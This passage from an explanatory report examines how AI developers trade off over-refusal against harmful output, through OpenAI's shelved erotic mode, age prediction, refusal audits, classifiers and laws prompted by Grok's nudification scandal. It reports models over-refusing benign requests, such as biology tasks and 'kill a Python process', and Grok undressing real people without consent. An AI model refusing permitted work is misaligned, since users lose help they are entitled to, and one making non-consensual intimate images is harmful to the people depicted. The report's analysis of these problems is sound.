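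Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, also opposed the mode, and OpenAI later fired her. TechSpot and TechRadar report that the company says it fired her over an allegation of sex discrimination, not her objections, and that she calls the allegation "absolutely false". The timing looks bad for OpenAI but doesn't show which account is true.

OpenAI also had trouble building the mode. It had trained its models to avoid explicit material and now had to train them to write some of it. The Next Web reports that when engineers used data with sexual content, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out. According to The Decoder, OpenAI struggled to allow erotica while reliably blocking non-consensual scenarios and child sexual abuse material.

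OpenAI planned to launch the mode with text only, excluding erotic images, voice and video. That would have avoided most of the kind of harm Grok had caused, since the mode could not have generated images of real people undressed. The remaining risks were mainly to ChatGPT's own users, especially children whom OpenAI mistook for adults.

### How ChatGPT guesses a user's age

OpenAI began introducing age prediction on 20 January 2026. A separate model estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model uses how long the account has existed, when the user is usually active, how they use ChatGPT over time and what age they have stated. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics the user talks about. OpenAI doesn't publish the weight given to each signal.

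If the model estimates that the user may be a minor, ChatGPT applies the teen restrictions, which include limits on gore and on sexual, romantic or violent role-play. It also applies them when OpenAI has too little information to be confident. The estimate can change, so an adult may get the teen restrictions after months of using the ordinary version.

He can appeal through his account settings. Persona, an outside company, asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. If Persona confirms he is an adult, ChatGPT removes the restrictions and OpenAI stops predicting his age. OpenAI says it never receives the selfie or the ID and that Persona deletes them within seven days.

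The system can mistake a minor for an adult, which in an erotic mode would mean giving a child sexual material, or mistake an adult for a minor, which leads ChatGPT to refuse requests it should allow. Only the misclassified adult has a reason to appeal. A 15-year-old given the adult version will probably not report it, so OpenAI can't use complaints to measure how often this happens.

### Twelve million minors

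The Journal reported that at one point the system was taking minors for adults about 12% of the time, and that about 100 million under-18s used ChatGPT each week. That gives

100,000,000 × 0.12 = 12,000,000

minors a week whom ChatGPT would have treated as adults. OpenAI replied that its system performed to industry standards and that none would ever be foolproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

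The Financial Times later put the error rate above 10%, and The Next Web took this to mean that the system could misjudge about one in ten of all users. That would be 80 million people, most of them adults, based on the roughly 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had in October 2025. An error rate of one in ten among minors alone would affect 10 million.

Not all of the 12 million minors who could have got access would have asked for erotica. If one in 20 had, 600,000 minors a week would have had erotic chats. OpenAI would have needed an error rate under 1% to keep the number of minors with access below 1 million.

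OpenAI could have lowered the rate with a stricter threshold, but it would then have misjudged more adults, and it hasn't published how many it misjudges. The following example assumes 800 million weekly users, of whom 100 million are minors. Only the 12% comes from the reporting, and the other rates are invented.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Minors treated as adults | 12%, or 12 million | 4%, or 4 million |
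| Adults treated as minors | 3%, or 21 million | 12%, or 84 million |

The stricter threshold keeps out 8 million more minors, but it also requires 63 million more adults to prove their age or use the teen version. Even if three-quarters of the 84 million adults affected verified their age, 21 million would remain in the teen version. OpenAI shows no ads there, so it would lose some advertising revenue from each of them, as well as goodwill.

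How much the 12% mattered depends on whether every user would have had to prove their age, which OpenAI never settled in public. Altman had promised erotica for "verified adults", and Business Today reports that the mode would probably have required users to verify that they were over 18. If everyone had needed a selfie or an ID, a wrong prediction alone would not have let a child in. The child would also have had to fool Persona or borrow an adult's account. But every adult who wanted an erotic story would have faced the same check, and many would probably have gone elsewhere. If OpenAI had relied on prediction for most people, as The Next Web describes, adults would have had easier access, but the 12 million would have been a real problem.

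Later tests suggest that age prediction still misses obvious cases. The *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026 by the Youth AI Safety Institute, a branch of Common Sense Media, used accounts that testers had registered as adults. Over a week, the testers sent about 1,000 messages that suggested a much younger user, mentioning puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. They then said repeatedly that they were 13. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) reports that ChatGPT acknowledged the stated age in its replies but never moved the accounts to the teen version.

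A week may be too short to test a system that relies partly on habits over time, and adults pretending to be 13 may not use ChatGPT at the hours a 13-year-old would. So the test can't provide a better figure than the 12%. But a user saying he is 13 is about as clear a signal as OpenAI could hope for. At present, a child in the adult version still runs into ChatGPT's general limits on erotica. An erotic mode that relied on age prediction alone would have removed that second barrier.

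### What OpenAI said and what probably decided it

When OpenAI confirmed the hold in March, it told the Financial Times that it wanted to conduct long-term research on erotic chats and emotional attachment because there wasn't yet enough "empirical evidence". It also said it wanted to concentrate on core tools such as coding assistants and drop "side quests", according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* (2026). The company told Agence France-Presse that it had "nothing further to add", according to The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). The objections from investors and most of those from staff were reported by the newspapers' sources, though The Decoder says OpenAI had earlier acknowledged that internal concerns and technical problems contributed to the delay.

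The lack of research can't by itself explain why OpenAI dropped the mode when it did, because there was no more evidence in October 2025, when Altman promised the mode. The council's vote can't explain the timing by itself either, because OpenAI learned of it in January and still said in early March that the mode was coming.

Something else must have changed that month, most likely the company's strategy. OpenAI closed its Sora video app in the same week, which ended a planned $1 billion investment from Disney. It was trying to build a "super app" around ChatGPT and its coding tools, and preparing for a possible stock market listing as early as the fourth quarter. Sora had nothing to do with erotic chat, so its closure is good evidence that OpenAI was cutting side projects and hadn't invented that explanation to hide an embarrassing retreat. But Sora also used a lot of computing power for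 little revenue. Text is much cheaper to generate than video, so computing costs are a weaker reason for dropping erotica than for closing Sora.

Investors' fears also fit the timing of the decision. The Grok scandal was recent, and OpenAI had just told investors that lawsuits over users' deaths were among the main risks to its business. A company about to sell shares has a strong reason to avoid giving the families' lawyers another argument. The new strategy and the old objections probably both contributed, because a project that managers consider optional is much easier to drop when advisers, employees and investors all dislike it.

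An erotic ChatGPT might still have made money. OpenAI never sold it, so there are no subscriptions or cancellations to count, and even the sceptical investors seem to have expected some gain. But the case shows that a small loss of other business can be enough to make such a product unattractive to a large developer. If the mode had earned the $400 million in the example above, losing 1% of OpenAI's other business would have wiped out the gain, even before any spending on moderation or lawyers.

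It's also unclear how much harm OpenAI prevented. Adults who wanted erotic chats could already get them from Grok and many smaller services, some with weaker age checks. Axios reported after OpenAI shelved the mode that demand for AI erotica was booming. The benefit is clearer for minors, since they already use ChatGPT for homework, and many who would have tried an erotic mode there out of curiosity would never have looked for another app.

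## Whether more precise controls remove the trade-off

A developer with a perfect filter would face no trade-off. Al Hasan and Biswas' May 2026 audit of 21 open models seems to suggest that developers could get close, because it found a correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance of only −0.032, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.89). If models could avoid one error only by making more of the other, the correlation would be strongly negative.

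### Why the audit doesn't promise a free improvement

The correlation can be zero even when every developer faces a trade-off. Suppose one developer has a good model and another has a poor one, and each tries a loose and a strict setting. The figures are invented:

| | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Good model, loose | 1% | 5% |
| Good model, strict | 5% | 1% |
| Poor model, loose | 5% | 9% |
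| Poor model, strict | 9% | 5% |

The correlation across these four results is exactly zero, yet each developer still has to accept four more points of one error to remove four points of the other. A customer of the poor model could reduce both errors by switching to the good one. The developer of the good model has no such option because its model is on the frontier, meaning that no available alternative improves on one error without making the other worse.

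The audit's results look much like this. On one of its tests, the Indian model Airavata refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still produced unsafe output for 11.7% of harmful ones. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-32B refused 0.17% of harmless prompts and produced no unsafe output, so replacing Airavata with it would improve both measures. Mistral-7B refused even fewer harmless prompts (0.04%) but produced unsafe output for 13.8% of harmful ones. Moving from Qwen to Mistral would therefore mean 13 fewer refusals per 10,000 harmless prompts and about 1,380 more unsafe outputs per 10,000 harmful ones.

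Qwen's perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the audit depends on AI judges. Its two judges agreed almost completely about over-refusal (r = 0.990) but much less about harmful compliance (r = 0.356). They often disagreed about answers that began with a warning and then helped. The audit also left out closed models such as ChatGPT and Claude. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) reports that an earlier study of 32 models did find that the safer ones refused more harmless requests.

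A developer could fix some of the errors in the audit without allowing anything harmful. Llama-2 refused to explain how to "kill a Python process", which means stopping a computer program. Llama-3-8B refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. In both cases, the model reacted to the words rather than to what the person wanted.

### Defences added to a finished model

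A business that rents or downloads a model often can't retrain it, so it adds a defence on top. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, tested 11 such defences on six small open models. They measured how often each model accepted unsafe prompts, how often it refused safe prompts that contain alarming words, and how often it refused ordinary questions. Their results for Mistral-7B include the following:

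| Defence | Unsafe prompts accepted | Alarming but safe prompts refused | Ordinary questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| LlamaGuard (a second model checks the answer) | 25.5% | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| Intention Analysis (the model first works out what the user wants) | 14.0% | 5.2% | 2.8% |
| PriorityGoal (instructions put safety first) | 10.6% | 6.0% | 0.0% |
| Self-Defend (the model examines the request for danger) | 1.0% | 80.8% | 67.7% |
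| PPL (a filter rejects improbable text) | 27.5% | 11.6% | 43.3% |

Self-Defend blocks nearly everything unsafe, but also most of what people would want to use the model for. It cut Mistral's accuracy on school maths problems from 55% to 1%. PriorityGoal seems to offer the best trade-off here, but it made Qwen2-7B accept more unsafe prompts and cut that model's maths accuracy from 80% to 2%.

Nine of the 11 defences made Mistral accept fewer unsafe prompts but refuse more safe prompts that sounded alarming. The increase in refusals was sometimes tiny, and LlamaGuard's may have been a single prompt. The other two defences made Mistral both accept more unsafe prompts and refuse more of the safe ones.

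Zhang and colleagues recommend PPL for general assistants because it takes little compute and barely affects accuracy on standard tests. But in their own results, PPL led to refusals of more than 40% of ordinary questions, and few customers would keep an assistant that refused that often.

Controls also differ a lot in how much they increase response time and energy use. SmoothLLM, which answers several altered copies of each prompt, raised both by more than 400% on a Llama model. All these results are weak evidence about the largest developers, which have stronger models and can train safety into them from the start. But they are a good reason to doubt that a business can make a poor model precise by adding a filter.

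### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI has tried to reduce the trade-off by changing what it trains the model to judge. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a request for the battery, wire length and current needed to ignite a pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away. OpenAI's o3, which was trained to judge the user's intent, gave full instructions when the request sounded technical but flatly refused a slightly blunter request for the same information.

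Safe-completion training judges the answer. OpenAI first shows the model examples of three kinds of reply: a direct answer, a general answer without dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. The model then practises, and a scoring system gives each reply a helpfulness score *h* and a safety score *s*, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

r = h × s

With invented scores, three replies to the fireworks question might earn these rewards:

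| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General advice and where to find the specifications | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

Because the helpfulness and safety scores are multiplied, a reply that is only helpful or only safe scores low. The model therefore learns to give as much help as the policy allows. OpenAI also changed the policy so that the model can answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of well-known methods instead of refusing.

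Yuan and colleagues compared a model trained to refuse with a new model that differed only in this part of its training. Outside reviewers, using their own judgement rather than OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the old model's. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old one in 30%. But OpenAI's automatic grading found that the new model gave slightly more unsafe answers to malicious requests about illegal activity, though the company thinks those failures were less severe.

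The method also makes failures less dangerous. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. The two models differ in many other ways, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the training.

This is the best evidence that developers can reduce both errors at once, although it comes from a company testing its own method. Safe completion softens the refusal, but the developer still has to decide how much detail is too much. In the fireworks example, GPT-5 withheld the numbers that o3 had given and advised the user to consult the manufacturer and a licensed technician. Someone who already had a licence would have found o3 more useful.

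Softer refusals can still save a developer money. In Zheng and colleagues' study of 480 Americans, partial answers put people off less than half as much as flat refusals did. If a partial answer cost the developer half of the 1 cent assumed in the first worked example, the developer would have half as much to gain from loosening its limits, and the break-even cost of an added harmful output would fall from 21.5 cents to about 10.7 cents.

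*ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps a model's existing decisions about what to refuse, but adjusts the model's internal activity as it writes so that refusals include an explanation and a constructive alternative. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, try to improve the decisions. They found that models that reason before answering often use the reasoning as a "rubber stamp" for a reply they would have given anyway.

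One method rewards a model for exploring the harmful meaning of a request in its private reasoning, and separately for giving a safe final answer. A model that has considered both the harmful and harmless readings of a request should be better at recognising when it is harmless. The resulting model had the best balance of safety and refusals among open models of its type and size, but with 1.5 billion parameters it is tiny by current standards. A developer using this method would also have to hide the harmful reasoning from users.

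### Cheaper classifiers and who they block

Classifiers have become much cheaper to run and interfere less with ordinary use, at least for narrow subjects. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters meant to stop people from tricking Claude into giving dangerous information, such as help with chemical weapons. In a test on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations, the filters led to about 19 more refusals, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. This version of the filters added 23.7% to computing costs.

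*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage system. The first stage is a very simple classifier that takes almost no extra compute because it reads internal activity the model already produces. Only suspicious exchanges go on to the second stage, which adds a separate classifier that takes more compute. Anthropic reports that the system refuses 0.05% of real traffic and uses one-fortieth as much compute as the single classifier it used for comparison.

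A filter that refuses one request in 2,000 would hardly bother the average subscriber, but it could still block many of the requests from people who work on the filtered subject. If biologists make one request in 1,000 and the filter blocks half of theirs, the overall refusal rate is only 0.05%.

Weidener and colleagues tested requests of that kind on 19 models in May 2026. They wrote 47 protein-design tasks in three versions that differed mainly in the target. The benign version used a human protein with no known security concern, the borderline version used a dangerous or high-priority germ such as tuberculosis, and the dual-use version used a toxin or one of the most tightly controlled germs. They gave every model each prompt five times.

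| Model | Benign refused | Borderline refused | Dual-use refused | Dual-use minus benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 66.7 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 29.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 23.4 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 13.2 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 3.8 points |

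GPT-5.5 refused benign requests 6 points more often than borderline ones. With so few prompts, that difference could easily be chance, but a precise filter should have refused the borderline requests far more often. Safe-completion training, which OpenAI had introduced with GPT-5, evidently hadn't solved the problem in biology.

Claude Opus 4.7 is a clearer case of lost precision. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use request, so Opus 4.7 couldn't improve on that, but it refused benign requests more than twice as often. The change may have added protection against tricks the benchmark didn't include. If not, Anthropic gave up useful answers without making the model safer.

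Almost all of the Claude models' refusals cited safety policy. Weidener and colleagues think this points to a filter with a few standard replies rather than case-by-case assessment. Refusal rates also varied by task. Even with harmless human proteins, the Claude models refused 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme but only 10.1% of requests to predict a protein's structure.

Grok did best on the last column, which counts refusing dual-use requests as the right response. That is debatable, because Weidener and colleagues worded these requests as legitimate research, and a laboratory developing an antidote would want an answer. Grok also refused all 15 prompts in a separate set that openly asked for something harmful, as did GPT-5.5 and the Claude models. xAI could evidently build precise limits for biology, even though its image tools had generated undressed images of strangers on request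 a few months earlier. All these models have successors, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

### Anthropic holds back new models

A developer can also delay selling a product if its safeguards aren't good enough. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that in November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with the pace of development.

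Anthropic could have released a new model with strict filters and annoyed more customers like the biologists, or with loose ones and risked more misuse. The pause avoids both, but it gives up any revenue the model would have earned in the meantime. More precise filters might have reduced that loss, though safety and security involve more than filters.

It's hard to say how large the sacrifice is. Anthropic can still sell the models it has already released, so it loses only the extra business that a better one would attract. That loss will grow if rivals release stronger models during the pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that the company has "given up revenue" at many points for its mission. He also argues that responsible practices attract recruits and sometimes customers, so the company may recover some of the money.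 His examples of misuse are cyberattacks and biological weapons, so the pause provides little evidence about demand for erotica, which Anthropic bans anyway.

### Consent and age in sexual images

Sexual pictures are a special problem because the picture doesn't show whether the person in it consented. A woman might upload a holiday photograph of herself and ask for a nude version, and a stranger might upload the same photograph with the same request. The first result is her own choice and the second is abuse, but the two could be identical in every pixel, so a better image classifier can't tell them apart.

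Appearance is only a rough guide to age, since many 17-year-olds look like adults and many adults look younger than 18. An invented person has no real age, so the developer has to decide how young a character may look. A user can also write "aged 25" in the request, however young the character looks in the picture.

A developer that allows nudity has to work out whether the person shown is real, has consented and is an adult. A developer that bans it can avoid most of these questions, because its classifier only has to recognise an exposed body, which is visible in the image. Allowing nudity therefore requires much harder judgements, and the developer's mistakes are worse.

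Suppose, as an invented example, that a service receives 100,000 requests for nude pictures, of which 2,000 would show a child or a real person who hasn't consented. A ban that catches 99% of all nudes lets through 20 harmful pictures and refuses 97,020 harmless ones. A filter that tries to judge consent and age catches only 80% of the harmful requests and refuses 10% of the others, so it lets through 400 harmful pictures and refuses 9,800 harmless ones.

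Allowing nudity therefore adds 87,220 harmless pictures and 380 harmful ones. If each harmless picture earns the developer 1 cent, it profits unless the added harmful pictures cost it more than about $2.30 each. The harm to someone in a faked nude is likely far greater than that, so the developer could profit from a filter that victims would consider inadequate.

The developer could use a simpler rule, such as allowing nudity only for characters that users describe in words and refusing to sexualise any uploaded photograph. It would then only have to check whether a request includes a photograph, instead of judging consent. The rule would have stopped the typical undressing request on Grok. But it would also stop people from sexualising pictures of themselves, and users could still get a recognisable likeness by naming a celebrity or describing a colleague closely enough.

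Requiring a live selfie that matches the photograph would let adults edit their own pictures and would catch most strangers who pretend to be the person shown. It wouldn't prove that the person was acting freely, since an abusive partner could force them to sit in front of the camera. The developer would also have to handle face scans alongside nude pictures, and a leak of both would seriously harm its customers.

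Partial answers don't help much with image edits either. A general account of how car thieves work leaves out what a thief needs, but a faked picture of a colleague in underwear can still humiliate her. After X introduced limits in January, Grok kept making milder edits to pictures of women without their consent.

Written erotica is much easier to control when the characters are invented. The developer doesn't need anyone's consent, and it can refuse stories that describe a character as a child. It still has to know whether the reader is an adult, which OpenAI's age prediction often got wrong.

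## How regulators and courts change the calculation

In the last example, a developer profited from an imperfect filter for nude pictures unless each additional harmful picture cost it more than about $2.30. Since January 2026, governments have tried to raise that cost through measures ranging from blocking Grok to suing its owner.

### Blocking the service

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia did the same the next day. Both countries said the bans were temporary, according to *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after X promised better safeguards.

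A block is expensive because it stops a developer's harmless business too. In the worked example at the start, the loose setting gave 992,015 harmless answers per million requests, worth $9,920 at 1 cent each. Loosening had added only $268.65 of that. The number of blocked days a year that would cancel the gain in that country is

365 × 268.65 ÷ 9,920 ≈ 9.9

Both blocks lasted longer than that, though the actual loss would be smaller if subscribers had already paid for the month or used a virtual private network to get around the block. After ten days, people in the country have also lost as many harmless answers as the looser limits had given them.

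xAI had little revenue at stake. If the two countries had supplied a hypothetical 5% of Grok's 1.9 million subscribers at $20 a month, losing them for three weeks would have cost about $1.3 million. A block in a large market was a bigger threat to xAI, and Britain was threatening to block X at the time.

### Duties to assess risk

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to identify and reduce risks that their services create. The European Commission opened an investigation of X over Grok on 26 January 2026 and can fine a company up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, had opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act about two weeks earlier. It can fine X up to 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).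 The Commission's case was still open in early December, and Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its investigation in October.

SpaceX's AI and satellite internet businesses together took in $12.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the maximum fines would be about $3.1 billion in the EU and $5.1 billion in Britain, if regulators counted the whole group's revenue. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, but a one in 50 chance each year of the full British fine would cost about $100 million a year on average, more than the $78 million a year that looser limits earned xAI in the earlier invented example.

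A duty to assess risk is supposed to make a company identify a feature's dangers and act on them before anyone gets hurt. The duty did not work this way for X. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned or assessed Grok as a potential risk. Based on the legal and technical links between the two, she concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it. X's reports also treated the protection of minors mostly as a matter of age assurance. One called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still classed its spread as a "low risk item".

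A company that can leave its riskiest feature out of its report can satisfy this kind of duty for little more than the cost of writing the report. The Commission could prevent this by ruling that platforms must assess any AI system they build into their service, as Vergnolle recommends. A fine for the omission would also make it harder for other companies to claim that they had misunderstood the rule.

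### The EU ban on nudification tools

EU lawmakers agreed on 7 May 2026 to outlaw nudification tools, Euronews (2026) reports, and the ban began to apply on 2 December. It amends the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prohibits selling, supplying or using a system that makes realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. A second clause covers child sexual abuse material, with exceptions for purposes such as police work and safety testing. The ban on intimate images is narrower than much of the press coverage suggests:

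| | Inside the ban | Outside the ban |
|---|---|---|
| What the picture shows | Genitals, pubic area, anus, bare buttocks, bare female breasts, or sexually explicit activity | Partial nudity that keeps those parts covered |
| How it looks | Realistic | Cartoonish or physically impossible |
| Who is in it | An identifiable person who has not consented | An invented adult, or a person who has explicitly consented |
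| What an edit does | Exposes more, or changes the sexual activity | Changes only the background, contrast or brightness |

Written erotica isn't on the list either, so the text-only mode that OpenAI shelved would probably have been lawful.

A developer breaks the ban if it intends its system to make such pictures, as the makers of nudify apps do. It also breaks the ban if it lacks adequate safeguards and the pictures are a foreseeable result that users can reproduce without major technical changes. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the pictures or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. The developer must also correct misuse that it observes or that people report.

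Because the new rule refers to the state of the art, a regulator could cite other chatbots' refusals in the Reuters tests as evidence of what xAI should have been able to do. A careful developer's filter would then help set the legal minimum for its rivals, which could change how developers compete. Both developers in the earlier prisoner's dilemma would have welcomed a binding rule of this kind.

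Much of what users did with Grok in January would still be lawful under this ban, because a picture of an adult in a bikini usually keeps the listed parts covered. Fontana and colleagues found that users asked for less clothing or more nudity in 42.2% of 1,526 confirmed cases and for different or more transparent materials in 14.7%. At least 43% of the cases therefore involved neither request, and the ban probably doesn't cover most of those.

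The ban may not cover individual users either. Euronews describes it as covering people who create false intimate images, but the AI Act's duties on users don't apply to someone acting for purely personal, non-professional reasons. A man who uses AI at home to make a nude image from a colleague's photograph would be subject to criminal law instead.

Consent remains difficult to prove. Semenzin, an expert, told Tech Policy Press that whoever creates or shares an image should have to prove consent, so that victims don't have to prove its absence after the picture has spread. The regulation partly does this by requiring developers that offer nude pictures of real people to have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate those people's consent. The selfie check described earlier would be a start toward meeting that requirement.

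### What the ban costs a small nudify site

Fines for breaking the ban can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever is lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A nudify site with a turnover of €2 million would therefore face a fine of at most €140,000. With a 30% profit margin, it could pay that fine every year and still make €460,000 a year.

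The ban would hurt such a site more by cutting it off from customers. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reports that the ten largest nudification sites had more than 38 million visits in October, just over 6 million of them from the EU. Without any EU visits, the ten sites together would keep about five-sixths of their traffic.

Nine of the ten sites were still online on the afternoon the ban took effect, and the tenth, which operates under Estonian law, appeared to be gone. One afternoon is too short to judge the ban's effect, but delays in enforcement may last in some countries. According to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026), 81 members of the European Parliament had warned the week before that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing the ban.

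The European Commission has also targeted the services through which people reach nudification apps. Its *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* announced requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about how they keep these tools off their services. The Commission sent the requests under the Digital Services Act, so a large company that ignores the problem risks far more than a nudify site does. People can also complain to the authorities or go to court themselves.

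Openly shared models are harder to regulate. The Next Web describes an AI Forensics audit of Spaces, small apps that people host on Hugging Face, in which only 3% moderated their own output. The EU's rule could cover a Space that digitally undresses people on request. It is less likely to cover a general model that someone must first retrain to do this, because the developer is responsible only for results that people can get without "significant technical modification".

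### Removing images on request

The main American statute, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this requirement, and by 20 May it had sent warning letters to a dozen websites.

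The law changes the developer's calculation very little. A company that only makes pictures for private users has nothing to take down. If the developer's owner also runs the platform, as xAI's owner runs X, handling each reported picture takes some staff time, but only after other people may have seen it. The duty to remove reported pictures could still have helped the women whose reports X had ignored.

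*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether the Act and other shocks reduced activity on three websites where people make and share sexual deepfakes. The Mr. Deepfakes forum shut down about a week after the Act passed, though nobody has confirmed that the law was the reason. Its users seem to have moved elsewhere. The study found no overall slowdown, and in one year the three sites recorded more posting than Mr. Deepfakes had in seven.

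This is good evidence that the Act did not stop committed users, but the study can't show how fast the forums would have grown without the Act while image models were improving quickly. The study also predates the 48-hour removal duty, so it mostly tested the threat of prosecution.

Another study, *It Takes a Forum* (2026), suggests why that threat had so little effect. It examined forums including 4chan and found that users knew the Act covered platforms and people who share images, but not those who teach the techniques, promote the tools or request pictures.

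### What Virginia and Oregon want from xAI

On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X and xAI. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to push a lagging product to tens of millions of users. "For these Defendants, weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature," he argues in his complaint. He cites Grok's published system prompt, which instructed the model to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" didn't necessarily mean someone was underage. He also argues that putting image generation behind a paywall in January didn't stop the abuse but "simply made that generation profitable".

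xAI answered that explicit images of real people made without their consent have no place on X or in Grok. It said it had tightened its protections promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that those people should be prosecuted. In July it had already sued one of its own users over illegal images, according to Mike Masnick of the blog Techdirt, who also notes that police have arrested several people for making such material with Grok.

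Prosecuting users may reduce demand, but it leaves the developer's own cost per image close to zero. Virginia's claim would raise it a great deal. The state wants $2,500 for each wilful violation of its consumer protection law, compared with a break-even cost of 21.5 cents per added harmful output in the opening example:

0.215 ÷ 2,500 = 0.000086, or about 1 in 11,600

If each harmful output counted as a violation, loosening restrictions would stop being profitable once the state could prove more than one wilful violation for every 11,600 added harmful outputs. In that example, the model would produce 11,600 added harmful outputs over about 9.3 million requests.

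The court may count violations quite differently. Virginia sued under a law against deceiving consumers, and its main complaint is that the companies misrepresented their safeguards. As a hypothetical example, the penalty would be $25,000, a trivial amount for SpaceX, if the judge counted ten false public statements, but $250 million if the judge counted 100,000 misled customers. Virginia has left the actual number to be proved at trial.

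Virginia also wants the companies to give up any "ill-gotten gains", and Oregon makes similar requests. That alone would not deter a developer from loosening its content restrictions. If the developer loses in court half the time and repays the profit only when it loses, loosening them is still profitable on average.

Focusing on the companies' own statements and design choices may help the states avoid a common defence. Section 230, a federal law, largely protects websites from liability for what their users post, but the companies wrote their safety promises themselves. However, as with the states' suits against OpenAI, a developer could respond by promising less rather than protecting people better.

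### The criminal inquiry in France

French prosecutors are also investigating X and searched its Paris offices in February 2026. The inquiry began a year earlier with X's algorithms and later grew to include Grok's sexual deepfakes. According to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle links to, prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy over the deepfakes to inflate X's value.

That is only a suspicion, but if it were true, the break-even calculation would have left out the largest gain from loosening restrictions. SpaceX valued xAI at $250 billion when it bought the company in February, so publicity that raised the value by even 1% would have been worth $2.5 billion. A penalty based on Grok's subscription revenue would then be far too small. A criminal case can also put executives at risk of prison, a penalty the company can't take on for them.

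### Companion chatbots

State laws on companion chatbots target conversations rather than pictures. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a human. The state can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day for violations.

California's law followed in January 2026, with similar rules on suicide. When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from giving the user sexually explicit pictures or telling the user to engage in sexual conduct. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 plus legal fees, which makes small cases more attractive to lawyers.

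Both laws let adults have erotic conversations. They mainly penalize developers for lacking basic protections, which are cheap to provide. Displaying a reminder every three hours costs almost nothing, while a ban on open-ended chat, like Character.AI's, loses users. But California's extra duties toward minors depend partly on what the company knows, which could discourage developers from checking their users' ages closely.

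### Free speech and federal policy

American lawmakers have less power to restrict AI content than European ones because the First Amendment protects much offensive and sexual speech. In July 2026, xAI sued to block a Minnesota law against nudification technology. Masnick thinks Grok deserves "social shunning" for undressing people in images, but he calls the law "ridiculously overbroad" and expects courts to find it unconstitutional.

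A law is overbroad if it bans a large amount of protected speech along with the harmful kind. Courts can strike it down even when the company that challenges it has behaved badly, because the law also restricts other people's speech. Such a law can also lead to more over-refusals without helping victims. If a developer can't tell whether a court will treat a medical diagram or a satirical cartoon as an illegal nude, refusing both is the safe choice. The EU limited this risk by listing its exceptions in detail, but as a result its rules don't cover most bikini pictures.

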